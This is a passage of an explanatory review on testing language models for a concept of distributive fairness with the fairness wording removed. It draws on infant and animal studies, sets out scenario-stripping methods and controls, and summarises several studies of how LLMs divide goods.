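Infants tend to look longer at events they didn't expect. Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) used this tendency in *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, showing infants films of an actor handing out crackers or milk to two people. On average, the infants looked for 10.6 seconds at an uneven outcome, such as three crackers for one person and one for the other, and for 8.1 seconds at an even one. When the same food appeared without the people, the two times were nearly equal (7.1 and 7.4 seconds), so a preference for uneven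 images doesn't explain the result.

Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) had an experimenter give two toys to two giraffe puppets, and 19-month-olds looked longer when one giraffe got both. The difference disappeared when the giraffes were motionless objects. It also disappeared when the experimenter only lifted covers to reveal who had the toys, which suggests that the infants had expectations about the act of handing things out. In a second experiment, two women had a pile of toys to put away, and the experimenter then gave each of them a sticker. Infants of 21 months looked at this even reward for 58 seconds if one woman had done all the work, and for 30 seconds if both had worked. When the experimenter couldn't see who had worked, the two times were about the same.

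Sloane and colleagues themselves offer a simpler explanation, that infants may have learned a list of rules about how people usually hand things out. Evidence from Kenya fits this explanation. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, showed the same animation to infants from three societies. Swedish infants looked longer at an unequal division, Samburu infants looked longer at an equal one, and Kikuyu infants looked about as long at both. Meristo and Zeidler had predicted this because they thought infants in the strictly hierarchical Samburu society would see fewer even divisions. Each group had only 16 to 21 infants, so the finding needs replication.

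Studies of infants in their first year also conflict. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, found that infants as young as 4 months expected two puppets to get one cookie each. An earlier study found no expectation of fairness at 6 or 9 months, according to *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, propose that infants have a core concept of justice, but they call the evidence inconclusive and ask for replications across several laboratories. They add that nobody has tested whether infants take need into account.

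The best-known animal experiment is *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), in which Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys trade tokens for food. One monkey got a piece of cucumber for her token while her neighbour got a grape, which capuchins much prefer. *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2021) reports that the monkeys offered cucumber refused to eat it or to return the token in about half the trials, and that only females did so. Schweinfurth and Call reviewed 17 capuchin studies and found mixed results. Of the experiments that used tokens, five found an aversion to unequal treatment and five didn't.

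The rival explanation is disappointment, since the sight of a grape may make cucumber less appealing whether or not another monkey gets the grape. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) tested this by pooling the raw data from 23 studies of 18 species, with 60,430 observations. Unequal treatment had no significant effect. Animals refused more food when a better reward was visible, and it made no difference whether a partner received it. Schweinfurth and Call reply that capuchins who get their food without working for it accept the cucumber, even though the grape is just as visible. The pooled capuchin data come from only 43 animals and have a wide margin of error, so a real effect in that species remains possible.

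Each of these controls has an equivalent in text. Some of the monkey studies put the grape in an empty cage, which kept the tempting cue but removed the other recipient. An examiner can replace the two households with two shelves in a warehouse. If the model still puts more blankets on the shelf in the colder corner, it is responding to the cold rather than to anyone's need. The sticker experiment is an even more useful template because it kept the outcome the same and changed the reason for it.

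### Stripping a scenario step by step

Suppose an examiner starts with this problem: "Ana and Ben must share ten hours of pumped water fairly. Poor Ana is struggling with a parched field, while greedy Ben wants half for a field that is already wet. What would be a just division?"

The examiner first removes the fairness words, here "fairly", "greedy" and "just". A word list helps if it covers all the forms of each word (unfair, deserving, equally) and the examiner also applies it to the question and the answer options. The examiner also has to remove uses unrelated to justice, such as "Ana has just arrived", because they still expose the model to the word. "Share" can mean any portion or suggest an even one, so "send" or "hand out" is safer.

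The next step is to remove near-synonyms and evaluative words. "Poor", "struggling" and "already" all bias the reader toward one side. The scenario can give facts instead, such as that Ana's field has had no rain for six weeks and the soil in Ben's is wet. "Need" is a borderline case because it names a distributive reason without evaluating anyone's share, so it makes sense to write versions with and without the word and compare the answers. The examiner also has to avoid removing too much. If the scenario gives only two soil-moisture readings and doesn't mention that maize dies below a certain level, it becomes a test of farming knowledge.

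The next step is to remove cues from familiar games and puzzles, because a model may recall the usual answers to them. "Player 1", "points", "accept or reject" and a sum of exactly $10 suggest well-known economics experiments, and a flute or a birthday cake suggests a familiar philosophy example.

Finally, the examiner should ask for an action instead of a verdict, because "Is this division fair?" brings back the word that was removed. The model can give an allocation or a single number, or it can choose whether to adjust a finished division by moving one hour from Ben to Ana, moving one from Ana to Ben, or leaving things alone. Choosing an adjustment needs no arithmetic, but this format may bias the model towards the existing division, so the examiner should repeat the question with several starting divisions.

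After all four steps, the problem might read: "A pump runs for ten hours a day and can send water to one field at a time. Ana's field has had no rain for six weeks, and her maize will die within days without water. Ben's field lies beside the river and its soil is wet. Set the timer. Hours to Ana's field: __. Hours to Ben's field: __."

This version still can't distinguish a model that only maximizes the harvest from one that considers Ana's need, because sending her the water also saves the most maize. The problem matters more once the fairness terms are removed, because "fairly" also indicated which standard to apply. Experiments on dividing goods have the same problem when their prompts contain no fairness language. A scenario avoids it if the division that produces the largest total differs from the one that the strongest claim supports.

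The model can also introduce fairness terms itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and one that begins with "a fair approach would be" then computes the rest of its answer from text that contains "fair". The examiner should record how often this happens and also run a version that permits only a number as the answer. Spontaneous use of "fair" may mean that the model has identified the type of problem, or only that such words usually follow a story about two people and a scarce good.

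### Controls

Stripping can fail by leaving a clue in the text or by taking the reason out of it. Several controls help to detect this:

- Minimal pairs: two texts that are the same except for the one feature under test, such as whether Ana's field has had rain or whether the question contains the word "morally". If other details change as well, nobody can tell which of them moved the answer.
- Invented words: a made-up good with a made-up benefit, as in "each dax gives Ana 100 units of wug, and a person without wug can't sleep". The model has to work out the need from the definition, because no one has written about wug.
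- Other languages: a translation changes the words that usually surround the facts. Translators have to draw up a new list of fairness words for each language, since Italian, for example, uses *giusto* for fair, just and correct.
- Reordered options: the same scenario with the recipients and the answer options in every order. If the larger share goes to whoever comes first, the model is responding to position.
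- A comprehension check: a question about the facts in a separate conversation, such as which field is wet. A model that gets this wrong has misread the scenario, and its allocation says nothing about justice.
- Blind raters: people who don't know the hypothesis read the scenarios and mark any word that hints at who should get more. They also sort the model's written answers without knowing which version produced them. Sloane and colleagues took a similar precaution with the observers who timed the infants.
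- A word-counting classifier: a simple program that sees only how often each word occurs in a scenario and learns to predict who should get more. If the stripping worked, it should do no better than chance.

The easiest way to make the classifier fail is to use mirrored scenarios. "Ana's field is dry and Ben's is wet" contains the same words as "Ana's field is wet and Ben's is dry", but the two call for opposite answers, so a program that only counts words cannot get both right. A program could still get both right by giving more water to whoever is named last before "dry". Some scenarios should therefore mention the other person between the name and the fact, or make the dryness irrelevant by adding that Ana brought in her harvest last week. If the classifier performs at chance, no single word predicts the answer, but the model may still be using a pattern of several words.

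### The grapefruit pair

*On dividing justly* uses a pair of problems to distinguish dividing by need from maximizing total benefit. Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones gets 100 units of benefit from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 units from each grapefruit or avocado.

Avocados are useless to Jones, so suppose that Smith gets all 12. If Jones gets x grapefruit, his benefit is 100x, and Smith's is 50(12 − x) + 600, or 1,200 − 50x. The two are equal when 150x = 1,200, which gives x = 8 and 800 units for each man. The total benefit is 1,200 + 50x, so it grows with every grapefruit Jones gets and reaches 1,800 when he has all 12.

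Yaari and Bar-Hillel kept these numbers fixed and changed what they measured. In the need version, doctors have determined how many milligrams of a vitamin each man's body extracts from the fruit, and both men want the fruit only for the vitamin. In the taste version, Jones loves grapefruit and would pay up to $1.00 a pound for it, but detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits and would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. A third version reused the vitamin figures but presented them only as each man's beliefs about the fruit. Each respondent saw one problem and chose among five divisions.

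| Jones's fruit | Jones's benefit | Smith's benefit | Total | Need (163 people) | Taste (122) | Belief (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 900 | 750 | 1,650 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

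Most people equalised the benefit when it met a health need. When it satisfied a taste, the most popular choice was the division with the largest total benefit. Any rule that uses only the numbers would give the same answer in both versions, and so would always splitting everything in half. If a model's answers shifted as people's did, it must have responded to something in the description, although that might be the word "doctors" rather than the need.

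Varying the numbers also helps catch a model that has only learned to answer "eight". When Yaari and Bar-Hillel cut Smith's benefit from 50 to 20 units per fruit, Jones had to drop to 4 grapefruit for the benefits to match. In the need version, 82% of people chose that division, compared with 6% in the taste version. When they cut Smith's benefit to 9.1 units, equal benefits left Jones with only 2 grapefruit, and the share choosing that division in the need version fell to 38%. People were willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but many stopped when doing so left Jones with too little.

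The human figures are useful for comparison, but they don't establish which answers are correct. Most respondents were young Israelis applying to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, who had five minutes to answer the question at the end of their entrance exam. The exam setting may have encouraged them to look for a calculation, although people in relaxed lecture audiences responded in much the same way. The results also depend on the details of the need. In another health problem, where Jones needed some of one vitamin to use the other, the same combinations of benefits were possible, but only 37% of people chose equal benefits.

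The fairness wording is easy to remove from the pair of scenarios because it appears only at the end of the question, in "if the division is to be just". Yaari and Bar-Hillel themselves left that phrase out of a problem about an inheritance, which ended "How should Laban split the estate?"

The two versions are harder to turn into a minimal pair because one mentions doctors and metabolism and the other mentions prices and detesting avocados, so a word-counting classifier could easily tell them apart. A better design puts both kinds of fact in both texts. In one text the two men enjoy the fruits equally but absorb different amounts of the vitamin, and in the other they absorb equal amounts but differ in enjoyment. The figures 100 and 50 then describe need in one text and taste in the other, with nearly the same vocabulary. The answer options in the vitamin problems also stated how much vitamin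 each man would receive, which made the 800–800 division easy to spot, so an examiner should print such totals in both texts or in neither.

A limited search of preprints found no study that tested a language model on this pair, so how current models would answer is unknown. The closest work, by Hosseini and Khanna on dividing goods, uses other problems.

### Scoring the answers

Let E be the percentage of a model's answers that equalise the two men's benefits, which here means giving Jones 8 grapefruit and no avocados. The need–taste difference is

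D = E(need) − E(taste).

For the respondents in 1984, D was 82 − 28 = 54 percentage points. An examiner measures D twice for a model, once with the fairness words and once without them. The part retained is

R = D(without) / D(with).

The table shows three possible patterns. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Invented model | Need / taste, with "just" | D(with) | Need / taste, without | D(without) | Part retained |
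|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 30% | 50 | 74% / 32% | 42 | 84% |
| B | 78% / 30% | 48 | 14% / 10% | 4 | 8% |
| C | 6% / 5% | 1 | 5% / 5% | 0 | no useful value |

Model A's answers distinguish need from taste almost as well without the word "just" as with it, as the concept account predicts. Model C's answers don't reflect the distinction under either wording, so the rule-of-thumb account fits it best. Model C's R would be 0/1, and a single changed answer could change the ratio greatly. R is therefore informative only when D(with) is large, and a report should always give both differences beside it.

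Model B is harder to interpret. The word "just" may have triggered a learned association between health and equal amounts, or the model may have defaulted to maximising the total when the word was absent. The other answers help decide between these explanations. If B now gives Jones all 12 grapefruit in both versions, it has probably changed its standard. The examiner could then try a swap question, or tell the model that it works for both men, and see whether the difference returns.

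The average number of grapefruit given to Jones would be a poor substitute for E because answers above and below 8 partly cancel out. This makes the gap between the human respondents' averages look small, at 8.0 grapefruit in the need version and about 9.4 in the taste version.

Even with 200 answers for each version and wording, sampling error is large, and the 95% range for model A's retained part runs from about 60% to just over 100%. Repeating a single prompt 200 times also does not show how a model responds to other phrasings, and the paraphrases in the study by Libert and colleagues sometimes changed a model's choices almost completely. A better design uses several dozen paraphrases of each version and treats each one as a single observation. A group of people should answer the stripped versions too, since everyone in the 1984 study saw the word "just" and human answers may also shift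 without it.

### When the model has seen the test

Training-data leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the test or published results about it. The grapefruit problem was published in 1984, along with its numbers and the share of people who chose each answer, so a model could give Jones 8 grapefruit because its training text reports that most people do.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) examines this problem in a different kind of experiment. Other researchers had repeatedly paired up copies of a model and asked each copy to pick a letter. Both copies gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over many rounds the whole population settled on one letter, which the researchers took to be a social convention emerging spontaneously. They had also tried nonsense strings in place of letters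 and checked that the models understood the payoffs.

Barrie and Törnberg described the setup to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether it resembled anything in social science. Most of the models identified a coordination game and its best strategy, which is to repeat a move that succeeded, and many also predicted that the group would converge. The models may have behaved like people forming a convention, or they may have reproduced what the literature says people do, and the behaviour looks the same either way. Recognising the setup doesn't prove that a model relied on recall, and asking about resemblances encourages it to find one. But that recognition does mean that human-like behaviour isn't enough to infer a human-like process.

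Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a game will stop a model from recognising its structure. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested this with tic-tac-toe, which they disguised in four ways:

- They left out the name of the game and replaced X and O with B and W.
- They had players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, with victory for the first to hold three that add up to 15. This is the same game, because the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15.
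- They added 5 to every number, so that the winning total became 30.
- They told a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

They then counted how often summaries of each model's reasoning mentioned tic-tac-toe. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, nearly every summary mentioned it under the lightest disguise, and 92% did with the numbers from 1 to 9. This fell to 26% with higher numbers and 19% with the river story. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, 74% of summaries still mentioned the game with the river story. These figures are minimums for how often the models recognised the game, since a model may recognise it without mentioning it.

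Models didn't always play worse when they recognized the game less often. With the higher numbers, the Gemini model still chose an optimal move 99% of the time, which is hard to explain by recall alone. GPT-OSS did so 78% of the time, down from 90% in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý conclude that disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall.

Replacing the grapefruit with batteries would disguise the problem about as little as replacing X with B. A new structure disguises it better. Suppose that 12 litres of water a day flow to two houses through separate pipes. The first house's pipe leaks a third of its water into the yard of another family, which has no other supply. If x litres enter the leaking pipe, the first house gets 2x/3, the second gets 12 − x, and the family with no other supply gets x/3.

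An even split between the pipes gives the three families 4, 6 and 2 litres. Sending 9 litres through the leaking pipe gives them 6, 3 and 3, which is the most the worst-off family can get. The total is always 12, so maximising it doesn't favour either division. Moving the leak to the second house's pipe reverses the split that is best for the worst-off family but barely changes the wording. A model that sends 6 litres down each pipe in both cases has either overlooked the third family or treated it as having no claim. The examiner can ask a follow-up question to check whether the model overlooked the family.

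Nobody has published human answers to a new structure such as the leaking pipe, so the examiner has to collect them. The model may still apply a familiar principle, such as helping the worst off, but applying a known principle to a new arrangement is much closer to having a concept than repeating a known result is. The protection also ends once the scenario is public and enters the training text of later models. Examiners can keep some scenarios private and ask the model, in a separate conversation after the test, whether the scenario resembles a known problem. Barrie and Törnberg also mention measuring how well the model predicts the exact wording of the prompt, since unusually accurate predictions suggest that the text was in its training data. They regard these methods as promising but unsettled, and they doubt that anyone can fully solve the problem of prior exposure without strict control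 over the training data.

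## Dividing goods when the word "fair" is removed

Three studies have tested language models on dividing indivisible goods, with the fairness wording changed or left out. In their main experiments, the recipients differ only in how much they value each item, so the results don't show how models respond to differences in need or effort.

### A request for fairness and a bare calculation

Cookson and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. In the standard version, five people divide 15 objects, and the prompt lists how much each person values each object. The researchers stated the goal in three ways:

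- Fair: divide the objects "fairly", with no definition of the word.
- EF1 as fairness: find an EF1 allocation. The prompt introduces EF1 as a fairness criterion and defines it mathematically.
- EF1 as combinatorics: satisfy the same mathematical condition, with no mention of fairness or of allocating goods.

They gave partial credit for near misses. The EF1 score of a division is the largest number α, up to 1, for which every person i values their own bundle at no less than α times any other person's bundle with one good taken out:

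vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ α · vᵢ(Aⱼ without g), for some good g in Aⱼ.

The welfare score is the total value as a fraction of the highest possible total. In the earlier example, A values three goods at 100, 55 and 30, and B values them at 40, 35 and 25. If A gets the first two and B gets the third, B values its own bundle at 25 and A's at 75, or 35 without the item B values most. The EF1 score is therefore 25/35, or 71%. The total value is 180 out of a possible 185, so the welfare score is 97%. Giving A everything would raise the welfare score to 100% but reduce the EF1 score to zero.

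These were the average scores when the prompt simply asked for a fair division:

| | EF1 score | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm that maximises Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The models' allocations scored six to eight points higher on welfare than those of the algorithm Spliddit uses, but at least 64 points lower on EF1. They came closer to satisfying EF1 on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.

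The researchers also varied how far the people's valuations diverged. At one extreme, each person's values for the 15 objects added up to 750; at the other, one person's could add up to 150 and another's to 1,350, so giving nearly everything to the person with the highest values produced the highest total. When the prompt asked for a fair division, EF1 scores fell quickly as valuations diverged, while welfare scores stayed high. Asking for EF1 as a fairness criterion raised all three models' EF1 scores, but they still fell as valuations diverged. With the combinatorial wording, the EF1 scores of GPT-4o and Gemini held steady, while Claude continued to favour a high total.

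Cookson and colleagues conclude that the best way to make a model follow a particular criterion is to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", because the word lets the model apply its own ideas of what is fair. Their evidence supports this for two of the three models. In these problems, the fairness wording was also associated with higher totals and more envy. This counts against the simplest version of the word-association account, in which "fair" prompts an even split.

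But the combinatorial version of the EF1 prompt removed the people and the goods along with the word "fairness", so any of these changes could have made the difference. It also turned a question about what people should get into a problem of satisfying mathematical inequalities, which a model could solve without any idea of justice. A useful fourth version would have kept the people, the goods and the definition of EF1, and removed only the fairness terms.

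The models also had to name a recipient for each object without writing out any reasoning. *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier manuscript on the same subject by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, left out OpenAI's o1 reasoning models because they cost too much to run. Answering object by object probably favours a high total, because a model can maximise the total just by giving each object to the person who values it most, whereas EF1 depends on what everyone has received so far.

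Hosseini and Khanna tested the effect of format directly by comparing free-form answers with answers that had to follow a template of this kind from the start. The most common division changed in three of ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven of ten for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the template, several models became more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most. Some of the preference for high totals that Cookson and colleagues found may therefore come from the format. The format can't explain why two models did better with the combinatorial wording, because none of the prompts allowed written reasoning.

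Other changes to the prompt had little effect. The models divided heirlooms among siblings and machines among corporate teams much as they divided objects among people, though the one-line descriptions gave them no reason to favour anyone. When there were exactly as many objects as people, the models were more likely to give each person one object, apparently as a rule of thumb, even when this lowered the total value somewhat.

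No one seems to have retested the three wordings on newer models. A model that can reason in writing could let the recipients take turns picking, which always produces an EF1 division, so the 2024 scores are weak evidence about current models. Repeating the comparison between wordings would be more informative.

### When the request names no goal

Hosseini and Khanna removed the word "fairest" from a request without replacing it with a definition. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model Llama 3 70B, mainly on ten small problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 study. Each model answered each problem 100 times. It could explain its answer freely, and a second prompt then asked it to restate its choice in a fixed format.

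The standard prompt ended by asking for the allocation the model considered fairest. In an experiment on four problems, it ended instead by asking for the "most desirable" allocation, for one "acceptable by all", or just for "an allocation". With all three endings, the models moved towards allocations with the highest total. In three of the problems, only one allocation has the highest total, and that allocation became every model's most common answer when the prompt asked for the "most desirable" allocation or just for "an allocation".

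Removing fairness language led to higher totals in Hosseini and Khanna's study but to less envy in the study by Cookson and colleagues. The results differ because Cookson and colleagues replaced that language with an exact condition, whereas Hosseini and Khanna left the goal open. The two studies suggest that these models default to a high total unless the prompt specifies another goal. A precise definition moves them further from that default than the word "fair" does.

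This change of standards weakens the case that the models have a concept of fairness, though it doesn't rule one out. The problems alone didn't prompt the models to protect whoever would do badly. In one problem, the division with the highest total gives the three people goods worth 47, 93 and 20 to them. A person with a firm sense of justice might object to this without being asked about fairness.

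The prompt also still began by saying that several people had asked for "a fair allocation", because only its last line had changed. Nobody knows how these models would have divided the goods without that phrase.

### Proposing a division and choosing one

In one of the ten problems, A, B and C divide four goods. A values them at 48, 4, 3 and 45, B at 25, 20, 40 and 15, and C at 2, 1, 45 and 52. The table shows the divisions that people in the 2007 study proposed most often, and which of these divisions each model proposed most often.

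| Value to A, B and C | Total | People | Most common answer from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 32.6% | no model |
| 48, 60, 52 | 160 | 28.1% | GPT-4o (43%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%) |
| 48, 40, 52 (one good thrown away) | 140 | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | 165 | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

People chose the equal division more often than any other, but GPT-4o proposed it only once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Across all ten problems, people chose a division with the smallest possible gap in 31% of their answers, compared with 7–9% for the models.

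However, all three recipients do better with 48, 60 and 52 than with 45 each, so GPT-4o and Claude usually gave an answer that is better under most theories of justice. Llama's usual answer is harder to defend. Compared with 48, 60 and 52, it moves one good from B to C, which raises the total by 5 but leaves B with 40 less.

Hosseini and Khanna then asked the models to pick the fairest division from a short list, which usually contained the divisions people had proposed most often. For the problem above, GPT-4o and Claude now chose the equal division more than 80% of the time. Gemini and Llama almost never chose equal divisions in any of the five problems tested this way. The options stated who would get which goods but not what those goods were worth to each person, so the models still had to add up the values.

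Each of the four goods can go to one of three people or to nobody, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible divisions. Only one of them gives everyone 45. A model has to find that division among the 256 to propose it, but needs only a few sums to choose it from a list. The models' explanations suggest that they didn't search through the divisions. They usually handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which often avoids envy or produces a high total but rarely makes everyone's value equal.

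The models also did badly when the prompt explicitly asked for equality. In another experiment, Hosseini and Khanna changed the last line to ask for the allocation in which everyone has exactly the same value. GPT-4o found it in 3–37% of attempts, depending on the problem, and the other models in 0–12%. One easy problem had three goods and five units of money. Giving each person the right good produced values of 45, 40 and 45, and the money raised the 40 to 45. In the original version, which asked for the fairest division, 55% of people proposed this solution, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers. When the prompt asked for equal values, GPT-4o found it 37% of the time and Claude 2%.

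So these models often failed to propose equal divisions because they couldn't find them. Inferring a model's values from the divisions it proposes risks mistaking a failed search for a moral preference. Cookson and colleagues similarly note that a model that misses the highest total may have given some weight to fairness, or may have failed to find the division that produces it.

One of GPT-4o's explanations shows how a simple mistake can hide a distributive reason. Its stated aim was to look after the person with the least. GPT-4o first gave three people one good each, worth 47, 48 and 20 to them. It then gave the one remaining good to the first person as the one "with lower total value", although the third person had the least. That good was worth 5 to the first person and 23 to the third, and giving it to the third would have made the division envy-free. If this explanation is roughly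 accurate, GPT-4o had a recognisable principle of justice and applied it wrongly.

Gemini and Llama probably had a different reason for not choosing equality. In another menu, every option was unequal, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap 89% of the time and Claude 73%. The option with the largest gap also had the highest total, and Gemini chose it 93% of the time and Llama 73%. Models that could not add up the values would be unlikely to pick the highest total so often, so Gemini and Llama seem to have chosen that option for its total. However, the paper numbers these options from least to most unequal. If the models saw them in that order, a habit of picking the first or last item would give the same result.

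Models given the menus were still asked for the fairest allocation, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o and Claude would also choose equality from a list that doesn't mention fairness. Testing that would show the word's influence much better than asking models to find a division themselves.

### Judging one's own share

A model doesn't have to search for a division when it judges a finished one. Han and colleagues had models judge divisions as recipients, using questions without fairness terms. In one prompt, the model is one of four pirates who have found ten items. The prompt lists the pirate's value for each item, and the values total $236. The pirate receives a trophy worth $43 and a jacket worth $30, and the other pirates divide the rest. The question is then, "Do you find your share acceptable?"

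The share is worth $73, which is $14 more than the $59 that proportionality requires (a quarter of $236). This pirate might still envy another, because the prompt doesn't specify how the others divided the rest. If one of them got the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, those items would be worth $101 by the first pirate's valuation.

Other versions of the prompt list every pirate's bundle, and some also state how much the other pirates value their own bundles and the respondent's. Two of the five versions replace the question about acceptability with an offer to keep the bundle or swap it with another pirate's. The researchers counted a refusal to swap as a judgement that the share was fair. An earlier study had put these problems to 150 people, 30 for each version. For each of those people, each model answered the same ten questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model.

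When respondents could see only their own bundle, people and models differed sharply. The paper's statistical model estimates that people accepted about 94% of shares worth at least a quarter of the total, and 87–88% of shares that fell somewhat short of a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all shares of at least a quarter and at most 2% of those just below. In the pirate example, people and Gemini would probably both accept, but they would disagree if the jacket were worth $10 instead of $30.

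When respondents could see every bundle, both people and models distinguished between the formal criteria. The table shows how often they accepted a share under each type of division, across all the versions that included it. A maximin share is the most that a person could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into four bundles and receiving the worst one. In the maximin-share divisions, the respondent got at least this much but less than a quarter of the total. In the EF1 divisions, the respondent envied someone.

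| | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 4% |

The models ranked the criteria as people did, with envy-freeness first, proportionality second and the weaker criteria well behind. But most models were much stricter than people about the weaker criteria. The models' individual answers matched those of the corresponding person 55–67% of the time. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, agreed with people most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, matched them 61% of the time. Models and people agreed most about very large and very small shares, where people also mostly agreed with one another.

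The ranking is the best evidence in these studies that models respond to more than fairness vocabulary. The questions didn't mention fairness, yet the answers depended on how a share compared with a quarter of the total and with what the others had received. (The word "share" may suggest an equal portion to some readers, but it also appeared in the questions about shares that the models rejected.)

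Self-interest predicts much the same ranking. In an envy-free division, respondents already hold the bundle they value most, so they cannot gain from a swap. In the other types, they may well prefer someone else's bundle. The swap results make this explanation more plausible. When a swap would benefit only the respondent, GPT-5.6-Terra accepted it 99% of the time, compared with 72% for people. It accepted 85% of the swaps that left both sides at least as well off, compared with 48% for people. People also accepted 17% of the swaps that helped another pirate but left the respondent worse off, whereas GPT-5.6-Terra accepted none. DeepSeek-R1 was less selfish than people by one of these measures, accepting only 35% of the swaps that benefited it alone, but it also never made itself worse off to help another pirate.

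A test of justice would need to include cases where the respondent gets too much. The study included shares worth at least half the treasure, but people and most models accepted nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every one until the prompt described it as a generous person who cares about others, and then it accepted only 37%. It also accepted about a third of the shares just under a quarter of the treasure, up from none. It could apparently treat a large share as a reason to object without any fairness terms in the prompt, but did so only when told to be generous. The other four models given this instruction accepted large shares about as often as before, or slightly more often.

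### How the question changes the standard

Offering a swap tests what respondents want rather than whether they judge a share acceptable. People called 73% of shares acceptable but kept their bundles only 31% of the time when offered a swap. GPT-5.6-Terra called 30% acceptable and kept its bundles 26% of the time, so the change of question made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 called only 25% acceptable but kept its bundles 46% of the time.

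Han and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the standards that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 applied in their written reasoning. When these models could see only their own bundle and had to say whether it was acceptable, they compared it with a quarter of the total in 75–100% of cases, depending on the type of division. When they could also see everyone's bundles and valuations, they mostly checked for envy. When the prompt offered a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. The effect of removing the word "fair" thus depended on what the question asked instead. The models supplied a standard of fairness themselves when asked what was "acceptable", but the swap prompt was no longer clearly about fairness, much as the combinatorial prompt of Cookson and colleagues was no longer clearly about people.

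The labels partly depended on fairness vocabulary. As a check, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 label the same reasoning, and it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on 78% of the answers. In some of the disagreements, the answer compared the answering model's own bundle with everyone else's without using explicit fairness language, and DeepSeek-R1 labeled it as self-interest or as having no fairness criterion. It missed the comparison even though its instructions defined envy-freeness, as the word-association account would predict.

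When the researchers put the fairness wording back by replacing "acceptable" with "fair", models approved fewer shares, so "fair" seems to set a higher standard, as it does for people. Asking about the whole "allocation" instead of the respondent's "share" also lowered approval. The switch to "fair" affected the advanced reasoning models less than the others. The concept account predicts this stability, but a fixed rule, such as rejecting anything below a quarter, would be just as stable.

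When the story's pirates became refugees and the treasure became disaster supplies with the same kinds of values, Phi-4's acceptance of shares worth at least a quarter fell from 100% to 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of maximin shares rose from 7% to 43%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. The new story gave no refugee a stronger claim than any other, so it's unclear whether the models were responding to hardship or to words such as "disaster".

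Finally, Han and colleagues tried to make two models answer more like people by training them on 1,190 of the human answers. On problems that were not in the training data, Phi-4's agreement with people rose from 46% to 73%, while that of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fell from 56% to 50%. Most of Phi-4's improvement came from problems where it was shown every bundle and asked whether its share was acceptable. After training, it answered yes to all of them, which raised its agreement because yes was the most common human answer, but it no longer distinguished between good and bad shares.

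## Equal splits in money-division games

Economists have long used two games to study how people weigh their own gain against someone else's share. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a second player, who has to accept. In the ultimatum game, the second player may refuse, and then both get nothing. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which human dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) gives the average human offer in the ultimatum game as slightly above 40% and the most common offer as half.

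Instructions for money-division games need no fairness terms. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a dictator prompt in which the model is told that it is paired with another player and asked how to divide $100, answering only with a whole number. But these games are weak as stripped scenarios, because training data probably includes a great deal about them and the instructions give no reason to favour either player. An even split therefore fits the word-association, rule-of-thumb and concept accounts equally well, just as it did with the six blankets. Finding what makes a model depart from an even split is more informative.

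### Offers that the other side can refuse

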